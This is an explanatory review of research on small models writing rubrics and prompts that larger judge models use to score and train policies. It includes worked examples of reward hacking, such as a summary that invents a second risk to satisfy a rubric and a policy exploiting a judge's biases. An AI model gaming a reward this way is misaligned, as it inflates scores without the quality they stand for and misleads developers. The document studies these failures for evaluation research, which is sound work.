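# When small models write the criteria that larger models judge and train by

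## What does it mean for a small model to write a larger model's criteria?

Large language models now grade much of what other language models write. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but a summary or a piece of medical advice has no single correct form, so developers give the grading model a list of things to look for, called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check one by one. Experts can write rubrics, but it takes a lot of work. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Many developers therefore have a language model write the rubric too, and that model is sometimes smaller and cheaper than the one that grades with it.

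### Three roles and one score

This kind of pipeline has three roles. The *writer* produces the specification, which is any text that sets out what counts as a good answer, usually a rubric but sometimes an instruction prompt. The *judge* determines which criteria an answer satisfies. The *policy* is the model in training, whose answers the judge scores. Papers use other names (rubric generator, verifier, student), and one model can fill more than one role.

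Take an invented task, to summarise a company's annual report. The writer reads the task and produces three criteria, each with a weight for its importance: the summary states revenue (weight 5), names two risks (3) and stays under 150 words (2). The judge receives the report, a summary and the criteria, and returns yes or no for each criterion. A common score, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used as a training reward, is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

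r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. Two short summaries then score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Accurate summary, one risk | Summary with an invented second risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| States revenue | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names two risks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Under 150 words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The summary with the made-up risk wins, and every verdict behind its score is correct. It names two risks, and no criterion forbids making one up. A stronger judge that applied the same criteria as written would reach the same totals.

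Adding the missing criterion fixes this only if the writer gives it enough weight. Suppose the writer adds "every risk in the summary appears in the report", with weight w. The accurate summary now scores (7 + w)/(10 + w) and the other scores 10/(10 + w), so the accurate summary ranks higher only if w is greater than 3, the weight that the invention earned.

Other ways of adding up the verdicts do not help here either. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) sorts criteria into hard rules and graded principles, counts the hard rules each answer satisfies, and uses the principles only to break ties. If all three criteria above are hard rules, the answer with the invented risk wins three to two.

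### From a score to a trained model

Most simply, a developer can use the score to rank answers, sampling several and keeping the one that scores highest. The other use is training, and two methods are common.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the policy write several answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If three accurate summaries score 0.7 and one with an invented risk scores 1.0, the average is 0.775. The summary with the invented risk gets +0.225 and each accurate summary gets −0.075. Most versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores, which changes the size of these values but not their signs.

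DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The judge builds these pairs before training. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts and used its judge to run a tournament among each prompt's answers, which produced 20,000 pairs. The pairs record only which answer won, so training treats narrow and wide wins the same.

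Either method would teach the policy to invent risks. This is reward hacking, in which the measured score rises but the quality it stands for does not. It can happen without any intention to cheat if the score rewards the wrong thing.

### How much the writer decides

A good judge may not make up for a mediocre rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics and judges on the same security reports on simulated cloud systems, 24 of them correct and 48 with planted flaws. Changing the rubric affected the pass rate for correct reports far more than changing the judge. With a hand-written list of six checks, the three judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. With a model-written list of twelve checks, they passed between 0% and 4.2%. Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report required something outside the task,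 such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which required a report to pass every check. When Asgari and colleagues let a report fail one check of a similar model-written rubric, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. A weighted sum would also be more lenient. The writer was Claude Opus 5.5, and the judges were Opus 5.5 and its smaller siblings Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so the writer was never the smaller model. We can only infer that a small model's rubric would determine a larger judge's verdicts as strongly. The inference seems reasonable, since the judges mostly just answered the checks they received, but a judge far more capable than the writer might behave differently.

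*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers a weaker hint of the same thing. It reports that on HealthBench, a rubric's text correlates with the judge's verdicts even without the answer. Some of this correlation arises because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, whoever is answering. But if the wording alone partly predicts the verdict, there is reason to ask who wrote the rubric.

### What the writer has seen

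Writers also differ in the input they receive. A writer G produces an *instruction-only* rubric, R = G(x), from the task x alone. It produces a *response-aware* rubric, R = G(x, y₁, y₂), from the task and the two answers being compared. An instruction-only writer can favour a kind of answer, such as long ones, but it cannot favour a particular answer because it has not seen the answers.

A good argument for showing the writer the answers is that it would not have to predict failures from the instruction alone. In the example, a writer that was shown the invented risk could have added the missing criterion.

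The model that writes the criteria may also prefer one of the answers. Suppose it reads two accurate summaries, one about currency losses and one about a lawsuit, and prefers the first, perhaps only for its smoother prose. It then writes the criterion "mentions exposure to currency losses". The large model acting as judge finds the phrase in only one summary and awards it the points. The judge has only confirmed a detail of the summary that the writer already preferred, even though the criterion looks like a neutral standard. If the writer is a small model, its preference has therefore decided which summary wins.

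In Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments, the model that writes the rubric sees the task and both answers, so its rubric could convey which answer it prefers. Their judge, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, averaged 55.0% on four preference benchmarks without a rubric and 52.8% with rubrics it wrote itself. With rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, it averaged 70.4%. This 15-point gain over using no rubric would be expected if the rubrics conveyed the larger model's verdict, but better criteria could also produce it. Testing rubrics that the 32B model wrote from the task alone would separate the two explanations. These experiments also used a larger model to write for a smaller judge, whereas a small writer would pass a weaker model's verdict to a stronger judge if rubrics convey verdicts in this way.

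Liu and Wang describe a different weakness, response-induced bias. A writer that looks for differences between answers tends to miss requirements that all of them satisfy or all of them violate. If both summaries invent a risk, comparing them does not reveal the error. The bias can also affect a writer that sees no answers. In several systems, a strong model contrasts good and bad answers to produce rubrics, and a small writer learns to reproduce such rubrics from the task alone. These rubrics are instruction-only when used, but the small writer may have inherited the gaps of the answers behind its training data. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about writers that learn from preference labels.

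Liu and Wang had a large model write each rubric from the instruction alone, without seeing the two answers, and judge the answers in separate sessions. They used the preference label only to discard pairs whose scores disagreed with it, which left 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. This filter keeps rubrics that happened to separate their pair correctly, so the answers still have some influence on what the small model learns.

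*CriticGen* (2026) describes a model that writes a new rubric for each pair of question and answer, with criteria tied to the failures that might appear in that answer. This may suit feedback on a draft, but it is awkward for ranking, because two answers to the same question can be judged by different criteria.

### Small judges and small labellers

Two other arrangements also place a small model upstream of a larger one, and their errors behave differently.

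In the small-judge arrangement, an expert or a large model writes the rubric and a small model applies it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to predict GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. Using this judge for the GRPO reward raised a 4B policy's score on a science rubric from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the policy's score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge. GPT-4o supplied both the classifier's training labels and the final scores, which may somewhat inflate the small judge's results. But in a blind check by members of the research team, the trained policy's answer beat the untrained one's on 72 of 100 questions.

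A small judge makes mistakes when applying a rubric, such as marking revenue as stated when it is absent. A developer can find these mistakes by having a stronger model re-check a sample against the same rubric. This re-check won't reveal a missing criterion, because the stronger model is using the same incomplete rubric.

A small model can also supply labels instead of criteria. It reads two summaries and marks one as better, and a larger model trains on many such labels. A wrong criterion affects every answer to its task, whereas a wrong label affects one example, and the larger model may still learn the right pattern from the rest. If the small model habitually leaves out the rule against inventing facts, it affects every task it writes criteria for. The difference is one of degree, since a labeller can also be consistently wrong.

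### Who writes in practice, and why

In published pipelines, a large model usually writes the criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara note that most rubric-based methods take their rubrics from human annotators or proprietary models. Judges are mostly large too, according to Xie and colleagues, and judging costs the most because it is repeated for every answer. In the pipeline of Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric had 7.5 criteria on average and the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. If the judge checks each criterion separately, one rubric leads to about 120 checks, and another pass over the same prompt adds 120 more with the same rubric. A developer who wants to save money therefore shrinks the judge first and keeps a strong writer, since writing the rubric is a one-time expense.

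The calculation changes when every question needs its own rubric, when a response-aware writer must write a new one for each pair of answers, or when the developer wants to train the writer. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write prompts for models of 7 to 8 billion. Only the small model's weights need to change, and the method works even if the large model is closed. The prompts steer the large model's answers directly, with no judge applying criteria in between. Ge and colleagues also found that models of any size can write misleading instructions that make another model perform worse.

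In GenRubric, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters write weighted rubric criteria from the question alone, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, applies them as the judge. Liu and Wang use 4-billion-parameter models for both roles. These size differences are small compared with the gap between a small open model and a frontier one, and many of the experiments on faulty rubrics used a writer at least as large as the judge, so conclusions about small writers rest partly on inference.

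Three questions matter most for anyone who uses a small model to write criteria. Which of its errors carry over to the judge and the policy? Does the larger model detect bad criteria, as it may well be able to, or simply apply them? How can a developer audit the small model when every score that might reveal a fault is based on that model's own criteria?

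## How are small models trained to write rubrics and prompts?

A small model can write rubrics without special training, but the results are poor. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write rubrics and then judge pairs of answers with them. It averaged 57.7 out of 100 on ten preference tests. After training, two copies of the model, one writing and one judging, averaged 70.1.

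A developer training a small model to write rubrics often knows which of two answers people preferred, or whether the answer to a maths problem is right, but rarely has a correct rubric for the model to copy. Each training method therefore needs a substitute for a correct rubric. Some methods check whether a rubric accounts for a recorded preference. Others reward the small model when a judge reaches the right verdict, or when a larger model does better work after reading what the small model wrote.

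### Learning from what separates two answers

OpenRubrics starts from preference pairs. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-Mini is given a task, two answers and a label marking the better one. It lists the task's explicit requirements as hard rules, then finds concrete differences between the answers and restates each as a general principle. For the two summaries of the annual report, it might find that the rejected one mentions a risk that isn't in the report, and write "the response supports its claims with the source". The instructions forbid topic-specific details, so a principle about that particular risk would be invalid.

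The next step is label-consistency filtering. A judge, here Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, reads the task, both answers and the new rubric, and picks a winner. If its pick matches the label, the rubric stays in the training data; otherwise it is discarded. The small writer then learns to produce the surviving rubrics from the task alone, so it has to predict which differences between answers will matter. A second small model learns to judge with the rubrics.

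| Writer and judge | Verdicts per pair | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B for both, untrained | 1 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B for both, trained | 1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B for both, trained | 1 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B for both, trained | 5, majority wins | 73.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini writes, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judges | 1 | 71.3 |

The trained 4B system beats the untrained 8B one by more than ten points, so at this scale training matters more than size. The trained 8B system beats the commercial models when it gets five votes to their one, but with a single vote it is 1.2 points behind. Because training changed both the rubric writer and the judge, it is unclear how much of the 12.4-point gain came from better rubrics.

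*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner answer because it tested new rubrics on a judge it left untrained. The teacher model, Qwen3-235B, diagnoses each of two answers separately on points such as factual accuracy and completeness, and has to quote the passage behind each finding. It then uses both diagnoses to write the smallest set of rules that tells the answers apart. After the same kind of filtering, a rubric writer with 8 billion parameters learns from about 3,000 examples.

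The untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks with no rubric and 85.8% with rubrics from this writer. With rubrics from a writer whose teacher had skipped the diagnosis, it averaged only 79.0%. A writer trained on only 1,000 examples reached 85.6%, close to the 86.0% reached by one trained on 12,000.

However, the CDRRM writer reads both answers even at test time, so its rubrics, like those in C2, may convey a verdict instead of better criteria. This seems to happen in one published case, where the task is to find the radius of four circles around a central one and the rubric requires the final value 1 + √2. A writer that produces this criterion has either solved the problem or taken the value from one of the answers, and the judge only has to compare numbers. One could test how much the rubrics themselves add by training the same 8B model on the same pairs to name only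 the winner.

The filter can also keep rubrics that don't help the judge, because it only checks that a judge given the rubric reached the right verdict. On the OpenRubrics tests, the commercial judge averaged 64.9 without any rubric. If it did about as well on the training pairs, a rubric that had no effect on its verdicts would still pass about 65% of the time. Unnecessary criteria can pass too. When Liu, Yang and colleagues randomly deleted a few criteria from rubrics made by the older method and retrained a judge on the shortened rubrics, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

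### Training the writer and the judge in turn

When a filter discards bad rubrics before training starts, the model that writes them can't learn from its failures. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, a system that lets the model learn from them. Rubric-ARM uses Qwen3-8B for both the rubric writer and the judge. It first trains each on existing rubrics and judgments, then alternates between two phases.

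In the judge's phase the writer stays fixed. It writes one rubric per task, and GRPO rewards the judge for choosing the labelled answer and for addressing every criterion in its explanation. In the writer's phase the judge stays fixed. The writer produces six rubrics for a task, still without seeing the answers, and the judge gives one verdict with each. The writer's reward is

R = 1 if o = o*, and 0 otherwise,

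where o is the answer the judge chose and o* is the answer the label prefers.

Suppose the judge chooses correctly with four of the six rubrics. The average reward is 0.667, so GRPO reinforces those four (+0.333 each) and suppresses the other two (−0.667 each). If the judge is right with all six, every rubric's advantage is zero and the writer gets no training signal from that task, even if a rubric contains a poor criterion.

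The order of the phases matters because the writer's reward depends on whether the judge is right. If the judge is right with probability p, the variance of that reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Training the judge first therefore gives the writer a steadier reward. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates, and also tested it. On the ten tests that OpenRubrics used, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 when the judge trained first and 72.4 when the writer did. Most of that drop comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4, so the order may matter less elsewhere.

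With five votes, Rubric-ARM reached 76.2, below the 78.5 of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger commercial model. Rubric-ARM's scores don't show whether a small writer can help a larger judge, because its writer and judge are the same size and trained on each other's output. Given the 8B writer's rubrics, Gemini-2.5-Flash might improve or drop towards the small judge's level.

### Reward from the larger model's work

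Small writers do serve larger models in experiments where the writer produces a prompt. In Weak-to-Strong Transfer, the method of Ge and colleagues, the small model reads a question and writes instructions, and the larger model answers with both in view. The small model's reward is

r = (1/K) Σ g(yₖ) − s

Here K is the number of answers the larger model writes with the instructions, g(yₖ) is the score of the k-th answer, and s is the larger model's average score over ten answers written without the instructions. If the larger model solves a problem in four of ten attempts without the instructions and in seven of ten with them, the reward is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

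A positive reward means the instructions helped. In standard GRPO, though, s doesn't affect what the writer learns, because it is the same for every set of instructions written for one question and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. So if all the instructions in a group make the larger model worse, training still reinforces the least harmful of them.

For maths, Ge and colleagues used their 1.5B writer and reported relative gains of 98% on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 45% on GSM8K (school word problems). Without this training, neither the 1.5B writer nor the 0.5B one used for alignment improved the Qwen models it advised.

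The headline gains of 98% and 45% are relative. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the large models must have started at 50.5% or lower for the first gain and 69% or lower for the second, which left them plenty of room to improve. The 1.5B writer is also a maths specialist, and may well be better at maths than some of the larger, general-purpose models it wrote for.

The alignment result, a relative gain of 134%, shows much less. A 0.5B model wrote prompts for larger models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. Two reward models built on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they supplied both the training reward and the final test score. So the 0.5B model learned to make a 7B model produce text that two small, old models rate highly. Because those models are such weak judges,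 their ratings are poor evidence of whether a person would find the answers safer or more helpful.

Even the percentage gain means little, because reward-model scores usually have no natural zero. A rise from 0.5 to 1.17 is a gain of 134%, but adding 1 to every score, which changes no ranking, reduces the gain to 45%.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence because most of its rewards come from checkable outcomes. The advisor is a small open model that writes advice for each task. It is trained with GRPO, using rewards based on the larger model's result. The researchers trained Qwen models as advisors to cheap commercial models, then paired the same advisors with much stronger models without further training.

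| Task and measure | Model used in training, alone → advised | Stronger model, alone → advised |
|---|---|---|
| US tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini, 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2, 67.2% → 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, text overlap (chrF) | GPT-4o mini, 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5, 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31.7 → 26.3 |

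An advisor trained with a small model can still help a frontier model, but the size of the benefit varies widely. The gain is largest on tax, where the frontier model gets between four and five more of the 25 test cases right. In translation most of the benefit disappears, probably because GPT-5 already handles much of what the advisor had learned to explain. On software, advice cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17% without lowering its success rate. The abstract gives 24.6% for that model, but this figure matches the step counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

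Training also determines whether an advisor helps or harms the larger model. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. In the software task, an untrained advisor saved more steps than the trained one, but Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 52.6% of issues, down from 61.2%.

In a smaller translation experiment, an advisor with 3 billion parameters raised a 7B model's score from 31.2 to 39.0 without changing the 7B model's weights. Training the 7B model directly raised its score to 42.4, so the advisor achieved about 70% of that gain.

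Other tasks show that a small advisor can help a larger model by learning something the larger model has no way of knowing. Asawa and colleagues gave imaginary users hidden preferences, such as for reviews of exactly ten words, and told the advisor only the user's name. A 7B advisor learned the preferences from its rewards and scored 0.94 out of 1 with GPT-4o mini. On MATH-500, where it had no such knowledge to offer, a 7B advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. This is consistent with the large maths gains of Ge and colleagues if those came from models that started with low scores.

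A small rubric writer might help a large judge, for instance by learning one company's house style from its past decisions. It is less clear how the writer would improve the judge's general sense of a good answer.

### What these objectives leave out

Rewarding a model when its rubric leads the judge to the right label does not ensure that the rubric states what people want, as another CDRRM case shows. A user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end language (run in the browser) or a back-end language (run on the server). Both answers being compared are correct, but the one labelled as rejected is longer and breaks off mid-sentence. The judge chose the rejected answer when given a rubric with three rules about correctness. It chose the preferred answer when given the CDRRM rubric, which has two hard rules: the answer must not break off mid-sentence, and it must include a clear conclusion summing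 up JavaScript's dual nature.

The second rubric is better for choosing between those two answers, but it leaves out much of what makes an answer good. A reply could call JavaScript mainly a back-end language, name the wrong software for running it on a server, and still satisfy both rules by concluding that JavaScript can do both jobs. Both mistakes would have failed the first rubric. The omissions do no harm if the second rubric is used only to compare its own pair of answers. But if a developer reused it to score new answers during training, answers with a correct conclusion and mistakes everywhere else would get full marks.

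The labels may also not reflect what people want. OpenRubrics used reward models with 8 billion parameters to rank the candidate answers for its science and medical pairs, so a rubric that reproduces those labels describes what a small model scores highly. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the models and datasets, particularly where criteria are subjective or depend on culture.

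Training like Rubric-ARM's, in which the writer learns only through a particular judge, can favour criteria the judge is able to apply over criteria that matter more. Suppose careful readers reject every summary with an invented figure, but a small judge can't detect invented figures in a long report. It judges at chance on the criterion "contains no invented figures", which therefore gets an average reward of 0.5. If the accurate summary happens to be the shorter one in 60% of pairs, the criterion "is concise" gets 0.6, and training moves the writer towards it.

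If that writer is then paired with a much larger judge, its rubrics will still omit the figures because the small judge couldn't check them reliably, even though the larger judge could have done so and been right almost every time. No experiment described here tests this directly, but it follows from the reward, and it is a good reason not to train a writer with a weaker judge than the one it will serve. The advisors that helped GPT-5.2 show that such a transfer can go well, but their reward came from whether the tax calculation was correct, which does not depend on a judge's ability.

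That difference limits how far the prompt-writing results apply to rubrics. Developers need rubrics for tasks where no program can check the larger model's result, so that result needs a judge too. The most convincing evidence for using small models as writers therefore comes from tasks that a program can check, where rubrics are least needed.

Training could also score the rubric itself. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rate whether a rubric is reasonable, comprehensive and suited to the task. Such a rating could show how little of an answer's correctness the JavaScript rubric checks, which agreement with the label cannot. But the rating is another model's opinion, and that model may overlook the same things as the rubric's writer. Some other systems write new criteria while the policy trains,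 using its latest answers.

Another way to test a rubric writer is to train a model with its rubrics and then test that model. *Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with rubrics from different generators, kept everything else fixed, and scored the resulting models against rubrics written by experts. On HealthBench, training with Rubricon's rubrics gave higher scores than training with a rival method's at every checkpoint. This is a better test than label agreement because the experts' criteria can include things the writer's rubrics leave out. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit that judge's biases could score higher in both.

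### How often is the writer the smaller model?

The writer and the judge are the same size in all three trained rubric systems. Rubric-ARM uses 8B models for both roles, OpenRubrics pairs them at 4B and 8B, and CDRRM pairs them at 8B and 14B. Larger models are used earlier, as teachers. CDRRM's 8B writer learned from rubrics written by a model about 29 times its size, so its rubrics partly reflect the larger model's judgment.

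These are research systems, and how often AI laboratories have a small model write criteria for a larger judge when training their own products remains an open question. CDRRM comes closest to industry, since several of its authors work at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, but the company may deploy something different. Among the research systems, GenRubric is the clearest example of a model writing criteria for a judge larger than itself.

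## Do smaller models write worse rubrics?

Smaller models usually write worse rubrics, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to most of a rubric's value, depending on the task and what help the writer gets. Most of the trained systems described so far changed the writer and the judge together, so their results can't show how much the writer alone matters. A cleaner test changes only the writer and keeps the judge and the policy fixed.

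Gunjal and colleagues tested this in medicine. Six models each wrote rubrics for several thousand HealthBench prompts. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on each set of rubrics with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They then scored the policies on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts, using physician-written rubrics.

| Writer of the training rubrics | Reference answer shown to writer | Policy's score |
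|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B | No | 31.1% |
| Qwen-72B | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians | – | 34.8% |
| Nobody (judge rates answers without a rubric) | – | 23.9% |

Without reference answers, the best and worst writers are only 3.1 points apart, and size doesn't predict their ranking. Qwen-7B did better than Qwen-32B and only 0.8 points worse than Qwen-72B, which is ten times as large. Qwen-7B's rubrics raised the score by 8.0 points over no rubric, compared with 10.3 for GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, so it is uncertain which of these writers were smaller than the judge.

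Much of the ranking may be noise. The ablation gives one score per writer and no error bars. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point, and repeating the training would add more variation. Two comparisons include what looks like the same set-up, o3-mini with reference answers, but it scored 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other. This 1.3-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between writers.

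The design may also hide real differences. A 7B policy may be too weak to benefit from a better rubric. The judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one rating from 1 to 10, so it could use its own medical knowledge where a criterion was missing. If the score had been a weighted sum of verdicts on each criterion, a missing criterion would not have affected it, and the writers might have differed more. The experiment covers only medicine, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the small models available now.

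### What a reference answer adds

Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised its result by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the six writers. An example from Gunjal and colleagues suggests why. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric therefore requires about 150 mEq. A model using only the formula might have written a rubric that required 780 mEq, and the judge would then have rewarded the wrong dose.

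This ablation compared rubrics with and without references only for o3-mini, so it doesn't show whether a 7B writer would gain more or less. A reference can also make a rubric too narrow. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research plans, taking both the questions and the rubrics from published papers. A policy trained on rubrics written from the question alone scored 13.19 on a test of innovative methods, while one trained on rubrics written from the question and the paper's method and experiments scored 12.29. This is probably because a research question has many good solutions, and criteria based on one of them penalise the others. Merging the two sets of criteria and keeping the most important ones worked best, at 14.16.

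### The gap between model-written and human rubrics

Even if physicians' rubrics train a policy no better than a model's, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between models' and experts' rubrics when they tested them directly in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, and experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. Models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

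| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most judges scored about 27 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The gap remained even for stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.1 points from its own rubrics, less than the 6.5 points GPT-4o mini gained from its own. In every row, the same model writes the rubrics and judges with them, so the table doesn't include a small model writing for a larger one.

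More computation didn't help either. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics per task instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and revising its rubrics didn't improve it. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

People had the same trouble with model-written rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. The model-written rubrics are therefore the main problem, since even a very good judge does badly with them.

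The models mostly miss requirements that the user never states. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic for an assumed rate, so it rewards an answer that uses a made-up 3% and fails one that asks for the rate. The gap between model and human rubrics is widest on safety tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash judged 25% to 29% of pairs correctly with its own rubrics and about 90% with human ones. In one safety task, the model's criteria checked whether the answer supplied the explicit content requested, and none allowed for a refusal.

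### Measuring what a rubric misses

Zhang and colleagues measure this by matching each model-written criterion against the human rubric. Let M be the number of human criteria and H the number that at least one model criterion matches. Let K be the number of model criteria and U the number that match no human criterion. Then

rubric recall = H / M

hallucination rate = U / K

Suppose the experts wrote five criteria and the model wrote eight, two of which match two of the experts'. Recall is 2/5, or 40%, and the hallucination rate is 6/8, or 75%. "Hallucination" is a little harsh, because an unmatched criterion may be a sensible one the experts left out. A language model does the matching, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

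Zhang and colleagues report these figures by prompting method, with recall between 26% and 54% and hallucination rates between 54% and 76%. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports them by model. Deng, Huang and Zhao had three versions of one model family write rubrics for 230 RubricBench tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was the judge throughout. The hallucination rates given here for those three versions are 100% minus the reported precision.

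| Writer | Recall | Hallucination rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-flash | 34.4% | 64.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 40.0% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3% | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| No rubric | – | – | 47.0% |
| Human experts | – | – | 75.1% |

The table compares successive versions of a model, so it shows the effect of a newer writer, not necessarily a larger one. The judge did no better with rubrics from the two older versions than with no rubric. The newest version cut the gap to human rubrics from 29.6 points to 20.2, but the judge was still only slightly better than chance. That version also had the highest hallucination rate, so in this small comparison high recall predicts a useful rubric much better than a low hallucination rate does.

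### Why equal scores need not mean good rubrics

Small and large models may score alike as rubric writers because their rubrics omit the same things. If neither Qwen-7B's rubric nor Qwen-72B's requires the response to ask for the missing interest rate, policies trained on those rubrics will share that fault, and switching writers will change little. This is an inference, since Gunjal and colleagues compared the trained policies and not the omissions in each writer's rubrics.

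Omissions also can't be the whole explanation. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's. If omissions held the policies back, that gap should have been much larger, particularly since physicians also wrote the test's rubrics.

The choice of answers probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that mislead judges, such as those where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. A judge using a rubric that misses the decisive requirement will often pick the wrong answer in such a pair. In GRPO the judge compares 16 ordinary attempts by one policy, and a generic rubric is often enough to separate the better attempts from the worse ones. A rubric's omissions therefore matter less for typical answers than RubricBench's 27 points suggest, but they may matter more for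 a stronger policy than the medical experiment suggests, because a stronger policy's mistakes are likely to be more polished.

### Where the writer matters more

The difference between rubric writers is much larger in software repair. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) started with 16 attempted fixes for each of 500 software issues. A model explored the code and wrote a rubric, GPT-5 used it to score the 16 fixes, and hidden tests showed whether the top-scoring fix worked. Picking a fix at random would succeed 39.6% of the time, and picking a working fix whenever there was one would succeed 65.6% of the time.

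With rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the chosen fix worked about 54% of the time. With rubrics from Qwen3-Coder-30B it worked 45% of the time, and with Qwen3-32B's about 43%. Rubrics from the three stronger models therefore beat random choice by about 14 points, while Qwen3-32B's beat it by only three or four. The judge, GPT-5, is almost certainly far larger than 32B, so this is one of the clearest cases of a small model writing for a larger judge. GPT-5's ability did not make up for the weaker rubrics. Using GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5 to judge with Sonnet's rubrics lowered the success rate by less than two points.

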